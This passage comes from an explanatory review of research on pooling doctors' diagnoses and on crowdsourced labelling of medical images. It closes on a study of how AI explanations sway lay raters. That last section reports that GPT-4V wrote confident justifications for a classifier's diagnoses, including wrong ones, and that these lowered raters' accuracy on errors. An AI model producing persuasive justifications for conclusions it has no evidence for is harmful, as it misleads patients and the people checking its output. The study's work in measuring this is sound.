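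One of the study's two datasets came from forty experienced dermatologists. Individually, they flagged 83% of melanomas and 17% of harmless lesions. Groups of three flagged 91% and 14%. If their errors had been independent, a majority of three would have flagged 92% and 8%. Pooling therefore raised sensitivity almost as much as it would have with independent errors, but reduced false alarms only a third as much. Apparently some harmless moles look like melanoma to most dermatologists, so pooling helps little with those. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* describes a similar pattern in a set of dermatoscopic images that were consistently difficult for both neural networks and dermatologists.

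Both of these studies report averages over randomly drawn groups, which can hide groups in which two poor doctors outvote an excellent one. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2016), in *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, therefore studied how a group's make-up affects its result, using more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors. Groups beat their best member only when the members were similarly accurate, as the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses* explains. When accuracy differed too much, the group did worse than its best doctor alone. This held for groups of different sizes and for best members of different ability, and it is consistent with the inequality for unequal raters in the mathematics of pooling. The same limit seems to apply when people can talk to each other. In the laboratory experiment in *A new measure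 of group decision-making efficiency*, groups detected more than their best member only when members were similarly sensitive.

Kurvers and colleagues tested a majority rule and a rule that adopted the most confident doctor's diagnosis. The second rule comes from Koriat's *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012). An earlier experiment had found that pairs did better on a perceptual task than either member alone, provided they could talk. Koriat got the same benefit without conversation by pairing people on a computer and taking the more confident member's answer each time. This suggests that much of what a pair gains from talking may come from learning which member is more confident.

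When most people were wrong, however, Koriat's rule did worse than the better member of the pair. He argues that confidence reflects how widely an answer is shared, whether or not it is correct. A dermatologist and most of her colleagues may all be very sure that an ordinary-looking melanoma is harmless. Choosing the most confident answer therefore does not protect against errors that a majority vote would also make.

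A clinic that does not know how accurate its doctors are cannot apply the similarity condition. Without pooling, it would realistically rely on whichever doctor is on duty, and in these datasets pooling nearly always does better. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2021), in *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy*, found that pooled decisions varied less than individual ones, both in accuracy and in how readily they flagged a case. With pooling, the chance that the woman with the brown patch gets a biopsy would depend less on which dermatologist she sees.

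### Finding good raters without known answers

In *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019) propose a simpler way than the Dawid-Skene algorithm to find accurate raters when nobody knows the true diagnoses. Their measure, decision similarity, is the average percentage of cases on which a rater agrees with each of the other raters.

To see how it works, compare two dermatologists with a colleague who is right 70% of the time, assuming that all three err independently. A dermatologist who is right 90% of the time agrees with the colleague when both are right (0.9 × 0.7) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.3), which adds up to 66% of lesions. One who is right 60% of the time agrees on only 54%. In general, if two raters have accuracies of p₁ and p₂ and the colleague has an accuracy of p, their rates of agreement differ by

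(p₁ − p₂) × (2p − 1)

The more accurate rater therefore agrees more often whenever p is above one half. If the colleague were right only 40% of the time, the better dermatologist would agree less often, on 42% of lesions compared with 48% for the worse one. Averaging over many colleagues protects against one bad comparison, as long as they are right more often than not.

Kurvers and colleagues used the measure to rank 101 radiologists on 155 of the mammograms and forty dermatologists on 108 skin lesions. The rank correlation between similarity and balanced accuracy was 0.56 for the radiologists and 0.83 for the dermatologists. It was 0.84 both for people forecasting political events and for students judging which of two American cities was larger. Twenty to thirty decisions per person were enough to identify good raters, whom the researchers then tested on other cases. Groups of three with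 high similarity also made better majority decisions than groups with low similarity.

That last result is compatible with the advice to choose raters who make different errors. Most of the agreement among these doctors was on correct answers, so choosing similar doctors mainly meant choosing accurate ones. Between two groups of equally accurate doctors, the one whose errors overlap less would still be the better choice.

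Like the Dawid-Skene algorithm, decision similarity is unreliable on cases that most people get wrong. Kurvers and colleagues call these cases "wicked" and found that raters with high similarity were no longer the more accurate ones on them. The measure can also fail altogether if some raters share errors on some kinds of case, although the researchers found no sign of this in their four datasets. In the earlier pale melanoma example, the dermatologist would have had the lowest similarity score, although she was the only one who recognised the melanomas.

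Rare disease causes another problem, which could not appear in these datasets because 17% of the mammograms and 25% of the skin lesions showed cancer. If dermatologists each flag 83% of melanomas and 17% of harmless lesions, with independent errors, any two of them agree on 72% of lesions, whatever the prevalence. Someone who clears every lesion without looking would agree with them on about 67% and rank last if a quarter of the lesions are melanomas. If only one in a hundred is a melanoma, that person would agree with them on 82% and rank first. With these error rates, the person ranks above the dermatologists at any prevalence below about 17%. A clinic that wanted to use the method would have to give its raters a test set with plenty of disease, or measure agreement separately for likely melanomas and likely moles.

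### Diagnoses from case histories

The doctors in the studies described so far chose between two options, such as recalling a woman or not, but a doctor who sees a patient with chest pain has to choose among dozens of diseases. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues studied this kind of diagnosis in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (2019), using the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students write up cases for others to solve. They analysed 1,572 cases and answers from 2,069 users. About 60% were residents or fellows (qualified doctors still in training), 21% were fully trained physicians and 20% were medical students.

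Each user submitted a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The researchers pooled the lists by giving each user's first choice 1 point, the second ½, the third ⅓, and so on. For example, one doctor lists pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), pneumonia and heart attack, a second lists pneumonia and then embolism, and a third lists only embolism. Embolism gets 1 + ½ + 1 = 2½ points, pneumonia 1½ and heart attack ⅓, so embolism tops the group's list. An answer counted as correct if any of its top three diagnoses matched one that the case's writer had in mind.

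Individuals were correct on 62.5% of cases, pairs on about 75%, groups of five on about 80% and groups of nine on 85.6%. Seniority made little difference. Fully trained physicians scored 63.9% individually, residents and fellows 65.5% and medical students 55.8%. Groups of nine that included no fully trained physicians still scored 82.1%.

The scoring may favour groups, because a doctor who enters a single diagnosis has one chance to be right, while a combined list usually fills all three places. Barnett and colleagues also ran a stricter version in which each user contributed one diagnosis and the group gave one answer. Groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 percentage points, so longer lists cannot explain most of the gain.

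The study also compared groups of non-specialists with single specialists, such as a cardiologist working on a heart case. The 54 specialists solved 66.3% of the 166 cases in their own fields. Pooled groups of two doctors from other fields solved 77.7% of such cases, and groups of nine solved 85.5%. This is good evidence that a few non-specialists can outperform one specialist on written cases. But the specialists were only slightly better than individual doctors from other fields, who solved 63.9%. On a task where specialists are far better than their colleagues, such as reading mammograms, a single specialist could easily outperform the group. None of the groups included lay raters.

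One member of the research team decided by hand whether each answer matched the author's diagnosis. When two members compared their scoring on test cases, they agreed well (a kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023), in *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, criticise this step as slow and open to disagreement. They automated the matching and applied it to 1,333 cases from the same platform. Single diagnosticians were right 46% of the time and pools of ten were right 76% of the time, according to the trade fair MEDICA. The two studies scored answers differently, so their percentages are not comparable, but both found a large gain from pooling.

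### General practice

A written case gives the doctor preselected facts, but much of a general practitioner's skill lies in deciding what to ask. In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024) formed virtual groups from two experiments in which British general practitioners had to request information. In one, 260 doctors diagnosed nine simulated patients on a screen. In the other, thirty saw twelve actors playing patients in a mock consulting room. Every case included at least one finding that pointed strongly to the right diagnosis, but doctors learned of it only if they asked.

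The researchers compared three rules for groups of three to nine doctors: choosing the most common diagnosis (the plurality rule), the diagnosis of the most confident doctor, or the diagnosis of the doctor with the most years in practice. The plurality rule was best throughout. Choosing the most confident doctor helped a little with the on-screen patients but not with the actors, where confident doctors were no more accurate than hesitant ones. Choosing the most experienced doctor gave worse results than picking a doctor at random.

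That finding is a problem for hospitals that let the senior doctor settle disagreements. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that doctors with long experience may be too quick to see a new patient as a repeat of an old one, or may be further from their training. The evidence that accuracy declines with experience is weak, because the link between seniority and accuracy was not reliably different from zero in either experiment. Seniority looked more useful in *The Potential of Collective Intelligence in Emergency Medicine* (Kämmer, Hautz and colleagues, 2017), which pooled the diagnoses of 285 medical students on six simulated emergency patients. Perhaps an extra year of medical school improves diagnosis more than an extra year of practice. Either way, a measured record of right and wrong diagnoses is a much better guide to a doctor's accuracy than years of service.

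Pooling diagnoses by the plurality rule improved accuracy for eight of the nine on-screen patients but reduced it for five of the twelve actors. Single doctors were right 63% of the time with the on-screen patients and 48% with the actors. The plurality rule tended to do worse on harder cases, where a wrong diagnosis was often the most popular one. Patients most needed a second opinion in these cases, but adding more opinions of the same kind pushed the group further towards the wrong answer.

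A computerised list of possible diagnoses partly solved this problem. Some of the doctors saw the list at the start of the consultation, before they had settled on an idea, and this raised individual accuracy from 63% to 69% on screen and from 48% to 57% with the actors. With the list, pooling reduced accuracy for only two of the actors instead of five. The benefit of the list grew with the size of the group, even though a shared list could make doctors' errors more alike and pooling less useful. This was probably because the list made the correct diagnosis the most common answer in more cases. The benefit did not grow in this way when doctors saw the list only after giving a preliminary diagnosis.

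### What virtual groups leave out

Thousands of simulated groups can make these results look more certain than they are. The 155 mammograms in the decision-similarity study included only 27 cancers, so a ten-point rise in sensitivity means fewer than three extra cancers caught. Drawing another 2,500 groups from the same radiologists gives a very precise average for those mammograms but adds no information about other women's cancers. The 2015, 2016 and 2019 papers also use the same radiologists' readings and the same forty dermatologists' diagnoses. They are several analyses of two datasets and should not count as separate confirmations.

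The radiologists also recalled a third of the healthy women, far more than they would in ordinary screening. They may have been more suspicious because it was a test, or because they kept coming across cancers. The midpoint between the average rates at which they flagged cancers and healthy women was about 55%. If the same radiologists flagged 60% of cancers and 8% of healthy women in daily work, the midpoint would be 34%, and a quorum of 55% would miss many of the cancers they disagreed about. A clinic that wants to copy the quorum would therefore need to set its threshold using readings from its own patients.

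The doctors and images were not random samples either. Of the 409 radiologists invited to the mammogram study, 101 completed it, and volunteers may be keener or more skilled than the rest. The study of forty dermatologists used lesions chosen for their good photographs. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues, 2018) pooled chiropractors' and radiologists' readings of 300 X-rays of the lower spine. Two experts had first checked that each abnormality was visible, which removed the hardest cases, where pooling would probably have helped least. Even so, the gain in sensitivity was statistically clear only for groups of seven or nine, although specificity improved in groups of every size.

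The reference standard may also be unreliable. In a companion set of spine scans, the share of abnormal cases rose from about 31% to 57% when the researchers counted doubtful pressure on a nerve as abnormal. *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* reports that eight expert pathologists agreed unanimously on only 424 of 792 lesions. On 72 lesions, no diagnosis won a majority, so the most experienced pathologist chose the reference diagnosis. If a crowd of dermatologists disagrees with one of those 72 diagnoses, the diagnosis itself may be wrong.

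Researchers can identify a group's best member from the scores, but a clinic has to choose before it knows them. A radiologist who truly catches 76% of cancers could easily score from 60% to 92% on a test with 27 cancers. If one woman in 200 has cancer, that radiologist would need to read about 5,400 screening mammograms to see 27 cancers, and some of those missed would come to light only much later, if at all. To address this problem in the spine study, Kurvers and colleagues chose the best of three raters on 70% of the images and compared that person with the majority on the other 30%. This is a fairer test than naming the best rater afterwards, because the top scorer has usually had some luck.

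Virtual groups also cannot show whether the doctors would have done better by talking. If one radiologist in a group of five saw a faint shadow that the others had overlooked, a vote would clear the woman by four to one. In a discussion, that radiologist might persuade the others to recall her, or the four might talk their colleague out of it. Wolf and colleagues argue that voting avoids such group pressure and saves time, but they acknowledge that they could not directly compare voting with discussion using their data.

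The doctors knew that no patient would suffer if they were wrong, and they did not know that they were part of a group. A radiologist who knows that four colleagues will read the same mammogram might look less carefully, or might recall more women because the others can overrule her. Either change would alter the error rates that the quorum depends on. The scoring in these studies also treats all wrong diagnoses of a disease alike. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a pulmonary embolism, for which a doctor who diagnoses a heart attack and one who diagnoses pneumonia both score zero. The first may still give drugs that dissolve the clot, while the second will give antibiotics and probably restrict fluids, which can do harm.

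## Experiments with non-expert crowds

Groups of doctors from other fields can outperform a single specialist, at least on written cases. To test whether people with little or no medical training can do the same, several research teams have recruited them online, taught them one narrow task and pooled their answers. Most of these teams wanted labels for training AI, and turned to crowds because specialists have too little time to label enough images.

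### A contest to diagnose skin lesions

In *Nonexpert crowds outperform expert individuals in diagnostic accuracy* (2023), Duhaime, Jin and colleagues collected answers on DiagnosUs, a phone app where people compete to label medical images for cash prizes. Duhaime heads Centaur Labs, which runs the app. For two weeks, users sorted dermatoscopic images of skin lesions into seven diagnoses: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (another skin cancer), one precancerous type and four harmless ones, including ordinary moles.

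About three quarters of the images were training images, for which the app revealed the correct diagnosis as soon as the user answered. The rest came from a set of 1,511 test images, on which users got no feedback. Users had 20 seconds per image and took 8.5 on average. Each day, the ten people who did best on the training images shared $125, with a top prize of $40. Users had to judge at least 100 images that day to qualify.

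About 144,000 answers came from 315 people, and 60 of them supplied over three quarters of the total. A typical test image received 24 answers. The average participant was right on 43% of test images, but 58% of all answers were right because the more accurate people answered more often. A project that collected the same number of answers from every participant would therefore probably have a less accurate crowd.

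The crowd's diagnosis was the one with the most votes, and its accuracy rose with the number of votes.

| Votes per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56.9% |
| 8 | 74.9% |
| All (about 24) | 78.2% |
| One experienced dermatologist, on average | 74.7% |

Eight votes together were right only 74.9% of the time, and tripling the number of votes added just three percentage points. If the errors had been independent and spread evenly over the wrong diagnoses, eight votes of this quality would have been right about 92% of the time, so most of the crowd evidently misdiagnoses some lesions.

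### The comparison with dermatologists

The paper's title calls the participants nonexperts, but 57% were medical students and another 9% were preparing for medical school. Only about 10%, or some 32 people, said they had no medical experience. The 78% figure combines their votes with everyone else's, so it doesn't estimate how well a crowd of lay raters would do. It is much better evidence of how well medical students do when they practise one task with constant feedback.

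The crowd's lead over the dermatologists is also less certain than the p-value of 0.0014 reported by Duhaime and colleagues suggests. That value means that a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 700 tests if the crowd were really no better, but it was calculated as if the dermatologists' 74.7% were exact. The 74.7% is an estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 70.8% to 78.6%, and allowing for this raises the p-value to about 0.13. The crowd matched the average experienced dermatologist but may not have done better.

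The 74.7% comes from a 2019 contest between 511 doctors and 139 algorithms. Each doctor judged thirty images drawn from the same 1,511, and the algorithms averaged about two more correct answers than the doctors (Becker's Hospital Review, *Machine learning outperforms human dermatologists in diagnosing pigmented skin lesions*). The doctors included 283 certified dermatologists, as well as trainees and general practitioners (The ASCO Post, *Performance of Machine-Learning Classifiers in the Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*), but the 74.7% covers only dermatologists with at least ten years' experience. It seems a fair benchmark for one such dermatologist. In a newer study of real-world cases, dermatologists with more than ten years' experience scored 74.2%, slightly ahead of the 72.2% for an AI model called PanDerm (McNulty, 2026, *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world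 skin cancer diagnosis*).

The larger problem is that the experiment compares a pooled crowd with individual dermatologists. If three dermatologists were each right 74.7% of the time and erred independently, at least two would agree on the right diagnosis for 84% of lesions. Real dermatologists make some of the same errors, so pooling would help them less, but the reader studies leave little doubt that it would help. Someone who needs labels would probably choose between a large crowd and a small panel of specialists, and the contest did not compare the two.

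*Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* (Rinner, Kittler and colleagues, 2020) also has no results for groups of experts, because too few experts judged each image. Its data came from a training website in Vienna that asked for the same seven diagnoses. Single experts were right 68.4% of the time, single non-experts 58.6% and groups of eight non-experts 68.5%. But "non-expert" meant anyone with less than ten years' experience of dermoscopy (examining skin through a dermatoscope), and 44% of the people who registered were certified dermatologists. The study therefore mostly shows that groups of less experienced doctors can match single doctors with more experience.

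The groups of eight and the single experts were equally accurate overall, but they made different kinds of errors. The groups recognised 76.9% of malignant lesions as malignant and 80.1% of harmless ones as harmless, compared with 74.0% and 85.8% for the single experts. Among 100 patients with malignant lesions and 100 with harmless ones, a group would catch about three more cancers than a single expert and raise about six more false alarms.

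Rinner and colleagues also found that people were more accurate when they answered faster than their own average, and they suggest discarding slow answers. This seems to offer little benefit in larger groups, since groups of eight scored 68.4% with only the fast answers and 68.5% with all of them.

### Rare diagnoses

A re-analysis of the answers from the DiagnosUs contest compared the crowd with its best members. For each test image, it used the answer of whichever rater had the best record on the training images. These answers were right 78.0% of the time, almost exactly as often as the whole crowd's vote, but their balanced accuracy was only 69.0%, compared with 78.2% for the crowd.

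Both results are possible because moles made up 60% of the test images. The top raters must have done slightly better than the crowd on common lesions and much worse on some rare ones. A nine-point gap averaged over seven diagnoses is equivalent to missing an extra 16% of the lesions in each of four of them.

Two of the rarest diagnoses in this set, dermatofibromas (firm bumps in the skin) and vascular lesions, are harmless, so higher balanced accuracy does not necessarily mean more cancers caught. The area under the curve (AUC) is a more relevant measure. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen malignant or precancerous lesion gets a larger share of "malignant" votes than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. The AUC was 0.784 for the top rater and 0.928 for the whole crowd.

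Part of that difference comes from how AUC is calculated. One rater's answer can only divide lesions into two groups, whereas 24 votes can rank them by the number of "malignant" votes, from 0 to 24. The finer scale is useful because a clinic can choose how many votes it requires to flag a lesion. But it also means the crowd could have a higher AUC than the top rater even if its yes-or-no decisions were no better.

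A crowd labeling lung ultrasound clips did poorly on the less obvious findings, although its overall score looked good. In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, Duggan, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked DiagnosUs users to classify short clips as showing no B-lines (bright streaks that can indicate fluid in the lungs), separate B-lines or merged ones. The reference standard was the majority opinion of six experts.

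| | Clips | Crowd | One expert, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No B-lines | 138 | 99.3% | 91.5% |
| Separate B-lines | 36 | 50.0% | 63.9% |
| Merged B-lines | 24 | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| All clips | 198 | 87.9% | 85.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | | 76.1% | 78.2% |

The crowd was slightly more accurate than the experts across all clips, but the difference could easily be chance and came entirely from clips of clear lungs. The crowd classified only half of the 36 clips with separate B-lines correctly. The experts did better on those clips, which could also be chance, but a hospital would most want more evidence on this kind of clip before training a model on the labels.

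This comparison gave the experts an advantage, because each had helped to set the standard. When Duggan and colleagues instead compared each expert with the majority of the other five, average expert accuracy fell to 80.8%, while the crowd scored 87.4%. The crowd's balanced accuracy was also higher, at 76.9% compared with 71.2%.

### Selecting raters or weighting them

Selecting raters by their training records would have made the skin lesion crowd slightly more accurate. Counting only the seven raters of each image who had the best records raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.3%. Counting the best eleven raised balanced accuracy to 79.6%. Both figures are slightly too high because the researchers chose the group sizes using the test results. A labelling project would have to choose the size beforehand, and choosing only one or two people would be a serious mistake if rare diagnoses matter.

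Weighting every vote by the rater's training accuracy, without dropping anyone, raised the crowd's accuracy to 79.6%. Log-based weights, which are optimal for independent raters, did equally well and gave a different label on only 0.5% of images. Weighting was also less sensitive than selection to which raters were included, since adding weaker raters did little harm when their votes counted for less. Among methods that ignored how common each diagnosis was, the most accurate weighted the votes of the best four raters and reached 80.5%, which is 35 more correct labels out of 1,511 than equal votes gave. Methods that also accounted for prevalence were more accurate, the best by about three to four percentage points over equal votes, but they had lower balanced accuracy as a result.

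A more elaborate method, similar to the Dawid-Skene algorithm, gave each rater a separate weight for every combination of true and chosen diagnosis, so it could account for a person who often mistakes moles for melanomas. With this method, the crowd's accuracy was 79.0%, less than one percentage point above simple voting, but the two methods gave different labels for 6% of images. Models trained on the two sets of labels would therefore learn different mistakes, even though the sets are almost equally accurate.

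These methods need cases with known answers. In simulations, weighting votes by each rater's accuracy did worse than counting them equally when each rater had judged only one to five training images, and began to do better at about twenty. The elaborate method needed about 500 images per rater. Few contributors to an ordinary labelling project would judge that many, so equal votes are a sensible default until raters have judged enough cases with known answers.

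### Correcting each person's probabilities

A vote also ignores how confident each rater is, so one who is 51% sure of melanoma counts as much as one who is 99% sure. In *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) asked raters for probabilities instead and corrected them separately for each person. The raters had to decide whether a white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of leukaemia.

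Their first experiment was closer to a test of lay raters than the skin contest. They recruited 400 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's general marketplace for small online jobs, and paid each $1 plus a possible $5 bonus. The workers studied labelled examples, practised on 24 images with feedback and then judged 120 without it. They were right 65% of the time and very overconfident. When they gave a cell a 0% chance of being a blast, it was one 28% of the time, and when they said 100%, it was one only 68% of the time.

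Each worker's test included twenty images set aside for measuring such biases. If p is the probability that a worker states, the corrected probability f satisfies

ln(f/(1 − f)) = α × ln(p/(1 − p)) + β

Epping and colleagues chose α and β for each worker to fit the true answers on the twenty images. An α between zero and one corrects overconfidence by pulling answers towards 50%, so α = 0.5 with β = 0 turns 80% into 67%. A negative β corrects for calling too many cells blasts. Changing β to −1 while keeping α = 0.5 turns 80% into 42%. For someone who is usually wrong, α can be negative, which reverses the answers. When β is zero, the formula is temperature scaling with T = 1/α, applied to each person's judgments before pooling.

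The crowd labeled a cell a "blast" if the average probability exceeded 50%. Correcting the probabilities barely changed individual accuracy but raised the crowd's from 81.6% to 85.1%. Suppose one overconfident worker says 95% and two careful ones say 40%. Their average is 58%, so the crowd calls the cell a blast. With α = 0.2 for the first worker, 95% becomes 64%, the average falls to 48% and the label changes. The correction acts like a weight, because people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy end up close to 50% and have little influence on the label.

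Six known answers per worker gave most of the benefit. When Epping and colleagues fitted each worker's correction using two known answers, crowd accuracy was 82.6%. It was 84.8% with six and 85.2% with ten. Needing so few known answers makes the method much more practical than one that needs hundreds of known cases per person.

The second experiment used DiagnosUs, where 78 people gave probabilities and another 97 gave yes-or-no answers. Of the 85 with some background information available, 32 were medical students and 21 worked outside medicine. The contest included 300 images to label, half of them blasts, and users also judged a separate set with known answers during the contest. The table also gives the accuracy of image classifiers that Epping and colleagues trained on each set of labels and tested on images held back from training.

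| Crowd's answers | Blasts recognised | Other cells cleared | All labels correct | Trained model correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no majority | 98.3% | 78.0% | 88.2% | 89.7% |
| Probabilities, uncorrected | 100% | 76.7% | 88.3% | 89.2% |
| Probabilities, corrected | 99.3% | 94.0% | 96.7% | 96.0% |

Asking for probabilities made no difference until the researchers corrected them, which removed 26 false alarms and caused one missed blast. Most of these users had labeled too many cells as blasts, perhaps because medical training teaches that missing a cancer is worse than a false alarm. In the first experiment, the correction instead led the crowd to find more blasts and raise more false alarms.

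A higher quorum might have removed some of the second crowd's false alarms without using probabilities. Epping and colleagues compared their method only with simple majorities and averages, so the 96.7% does not show that correcting probabilities is better than adjusting the threshold or weighting the votes.

### Models trained on crowd labels

The classifiers' accuracy gives some evidence of how label errors affect medical AI. When the second crowd's labels were based on five corrected judgments per image, 84% of the labels were right, but the model trained on them was right 90% of the time. It was as accurate as the models trained on all the uncorrected answers, an average of more than fifty per image. The model trained on labels from all the corrected judgments was slightly less accurate than those labels.

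A likely explanation is that combining five judgments leaves many random errors, which a model can average out, while combining fifty leaves mainly shared errors, which the model learns. This would also explain why the uncorrected crowd's tendency to label too many cells as blasts limited the models trained on its labels to about 90%. Collecting more votes from the same people would not have helped much.

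These results apply to unusually clear cases, since the study kept only images of cells that three specialists had independently classified the same way. Because their agreement defines the correct answer, each specialist is automatically right every time, so the study cannot compare crowds with experts. It also did not test crowds on the cells that specialists disagree about, where a hospital would most want help. Half of the images showed blasts, a proportion that would be very unusual in routine blood tests. The researchers decided to focus on correcting individuals after seeing how well it worked; their registered plan for the first experiment was to correct the whole crowd's labels.

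### Simpler questions for non-experts

Another approach is to ask non-experts only what they see in an image and leave the diagnosis to someone else. In Kentley, Weber and colleagues' *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* (2023), DiagnosUs users said whether each of 248 skin images contained dots, lines, blood vessels or other features. Dermatologists look for these features when diagnosing melanoma, and a model that detects them could output them as reasons for its answer.

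Users' agreement with the majority of a group of dermatologists typically had a kappa between 0.71 and 0.84, depending on the feature. The kappa for pairs of dermatologists was between 0.44 and 0.79. The users' figures were probably higher because a majority opinion is more consistent than one dermatologist's, and because the researchers excluded any user who scored below 83% on check images.

The researchers had also made the task easier. They merged the original 31 features into nine groups, because experts agreed poorly on most of them, and then dropped three groups. The images were high-quality examples chosen for the purpose. Kentley and colleagues also acknowledge that the crowd was not truly untrained. The 190 people who gave their occupation included two dermatologists and 21 other physicians.

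Uramoto, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic segmentation dataset authoring with simplified labels*, simplified a different task, which was to outline everything visible in images from gallbladder operations. A medical annotator would mark specific structures, such as the liver, the gallbladder and fat, while a non-medical annotator would mark only broad groups, such as "organ", "tissue" and "tool". To learn from the broad labels, the model adds up its probabilities within each group. If it gives a pixel a 60% chance of being liver and a 30% chance of being gallbladder, the pixel has a 90% chance of being "organ". Training on the label "organ" pushes that total up, but doesn't show the model which organ is correct.

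The researchers evaluated models with the Dice score, which is 1 when the model's outline matches the true one exactly and 0 when the two don't overlap. Every annotator labelled an equal share of the images. One medical annotator's labels gave a score of 0.696. Adding three non-medical annotators raised it to 0.737, while adding one more medical annotator raised it to 0.761. With a second type of model, one more medical annotator again helped more than three non-medical ones.

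The additional labels helped most with surgical tools but made the model worse at recognising the digestive tract, which the simple labels grouped with fat and the abdominal wall as "tissue". Even these modest gains are optimistic, because no non-medical people took part. Uramoto and colleagues simulated their labels by merging existing detailed ones, which left out the mistakes real annotators would make.

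In *Real-time near infrared artificial intelligence using scalable non-expert crowdsourcing in colorectal surgery*, real crowd workers outlined the bowel and the abdominal wall. Compared with experts' outlines, theirs had F1 scores (equivalent to Dice scores) of 0.86 for the bowel and 0.79 for the abdominal wall. A model trained on the crowd's outlines scored about the same, at 0.89 and 0.78. So a crowd can replace much of the expert labour of tracing two large structures, but it would be risky to assume the same for structures that take medical knowledge to tell apart.

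### What a crowd label costs

The skin contest paid out $1,750 in prizes, or about 1.2 cents per answer. Three quarters of the answers were on training images, whose diagnoses were already known. Counting only answers on test images, the cost was about five cents per answer, or 39 cents for eight votes on an image. Labelling all 1,511 images with eight votes each would cost nearly $600. These figures exclude the cost of running the app and of obtaining the known diagnoses needed for training.

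Filtering also raises the cost. The ultrasound contest paid $1,100 for 99,238 answers, but Duggan and colleagues used an answer only if the user had been right on at least 80% of recent clips with known labels. About a third of the answers qualified. Seven qualifying answers per clip were enough for nearly full accuracy, which meant collecting about twenty.

For images that specialists can judge quickly, the crowd may save little money. At the crowd's pace of 8.5 seconds per image, one dermatologist could label the 1,511 skin images in under four hours. At thirty seconds per image, the work would take about thirteen hours, and the prize money would pay the dermatologist nearly $140 an hour. The six ultrasound experts took about sixteen seconds per clip, so one of them could have labelled all 2,384 clips in roughly ten hours. In such cases, the crowd's advantage is that it is available at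 once and can grow without taking doctors away from patients.

Crowds can save experts' time and money when a task is slow. In *Task design for crowdsourced glioma cell annotation in microscopy images*, marking cells in a brain tumour image cost about $10 with crowd workers and about $120 with a pathologist, who would need half an hour. The crowd finished in hours, though some workers missed tumour cells. In the bowel study, an expert needed two minutes per image, and the crowd saved an estimated 902 expert hours on the training set.

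A project can also accept the labels on which the crowd agrees and send the rest to specialists. When at least 80% of the ultrasound crowd agreed on a label, it matched the expert majority 96% of the time. *Crowdsourced human-based computational approach for tagging peripheral blood smear sample images* likewise found that errors were very rare when Mechanical Turk workers strongly agreed about the shape of red blood cells. Specialists could then spend most of their time on images that divide the crowd, though they should also check a random sample of the others to catch errors that the crowd shares.

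## How lay people and clinicians judge AI medical advice

The crowds described so far looked at images that nobody had interpreted for them. People who oversee a medical AI usually also see its answer, which can influence their judgment. For example, if the answer is that a mole is probably melanoma because its border is irregular, a rater who had thought the border fairly smooth may look again and see it as ragged.

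When twenty raters read the same explanation, it sways them all in the same direction, so their errors become correlated and they may agree because of a single well-written sentence.

Overall accuracy also becomes a poor measure of a rater. A rater who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 90% of the time will be right 90% of the time but will catch none of its errors. Studies of AI advice therefore need to report accuracy separately for the cases the AI got right and the cases it got wrong.

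### Lay people and explained diagnoses

Xu, Hu and colleagues tested 623 people with no medical background in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026). After a tutorial on melanoma, each person judged whether each of twelve photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. An image classifier diagnosed ten of the twelve correctly.

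The researchers randomly assigned people to see the AI's diagnosis in one of four formats: with only a confidence level, with a heat map of the image regions that influenced it, with three similar images, or with a short written explanation. Some people answered before seeing the diagnosis and could then revise their answer, while others saw it from the start.

Among those who answered first, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11 percentage points. On melanomas it rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. The advice mainly reassured people who had been too suspicious and did little to help them find cancers.

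| Format of the advice | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives the figures in the last row as "about 13%" and "about 21%", but they are percentage points. Each person saw ten correct diagnoses and two wrong ones, so the average change is (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1)/12 = 7.65 points, which matches the overall gain.

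Written explanations therefore produced the highest average accuracy and the largest losses. The differences in overall gain between formats could be due to chance. There is somewhat better evidence that written explanations widened the gap between the two kinds of case (p = 0.035 compared with the bare diagnosis). If the changes in the table stayed the same, explained advice would do more harm than good only with an AI that was right less than about 61% of the time.

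The way the researchers produced the explanations helps account for the losses. They asked GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, to justify the classifier's diagnosis from visible signs, whether or not it was correct. The explanation was therefore no evidence that the diagnosis was correct. In one case, the classifier had labelled an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V justified this by noting that the mole's two halves did not match. The explanations rarely mentioned signs that were absent but often relied on faint or ambiguous ones.

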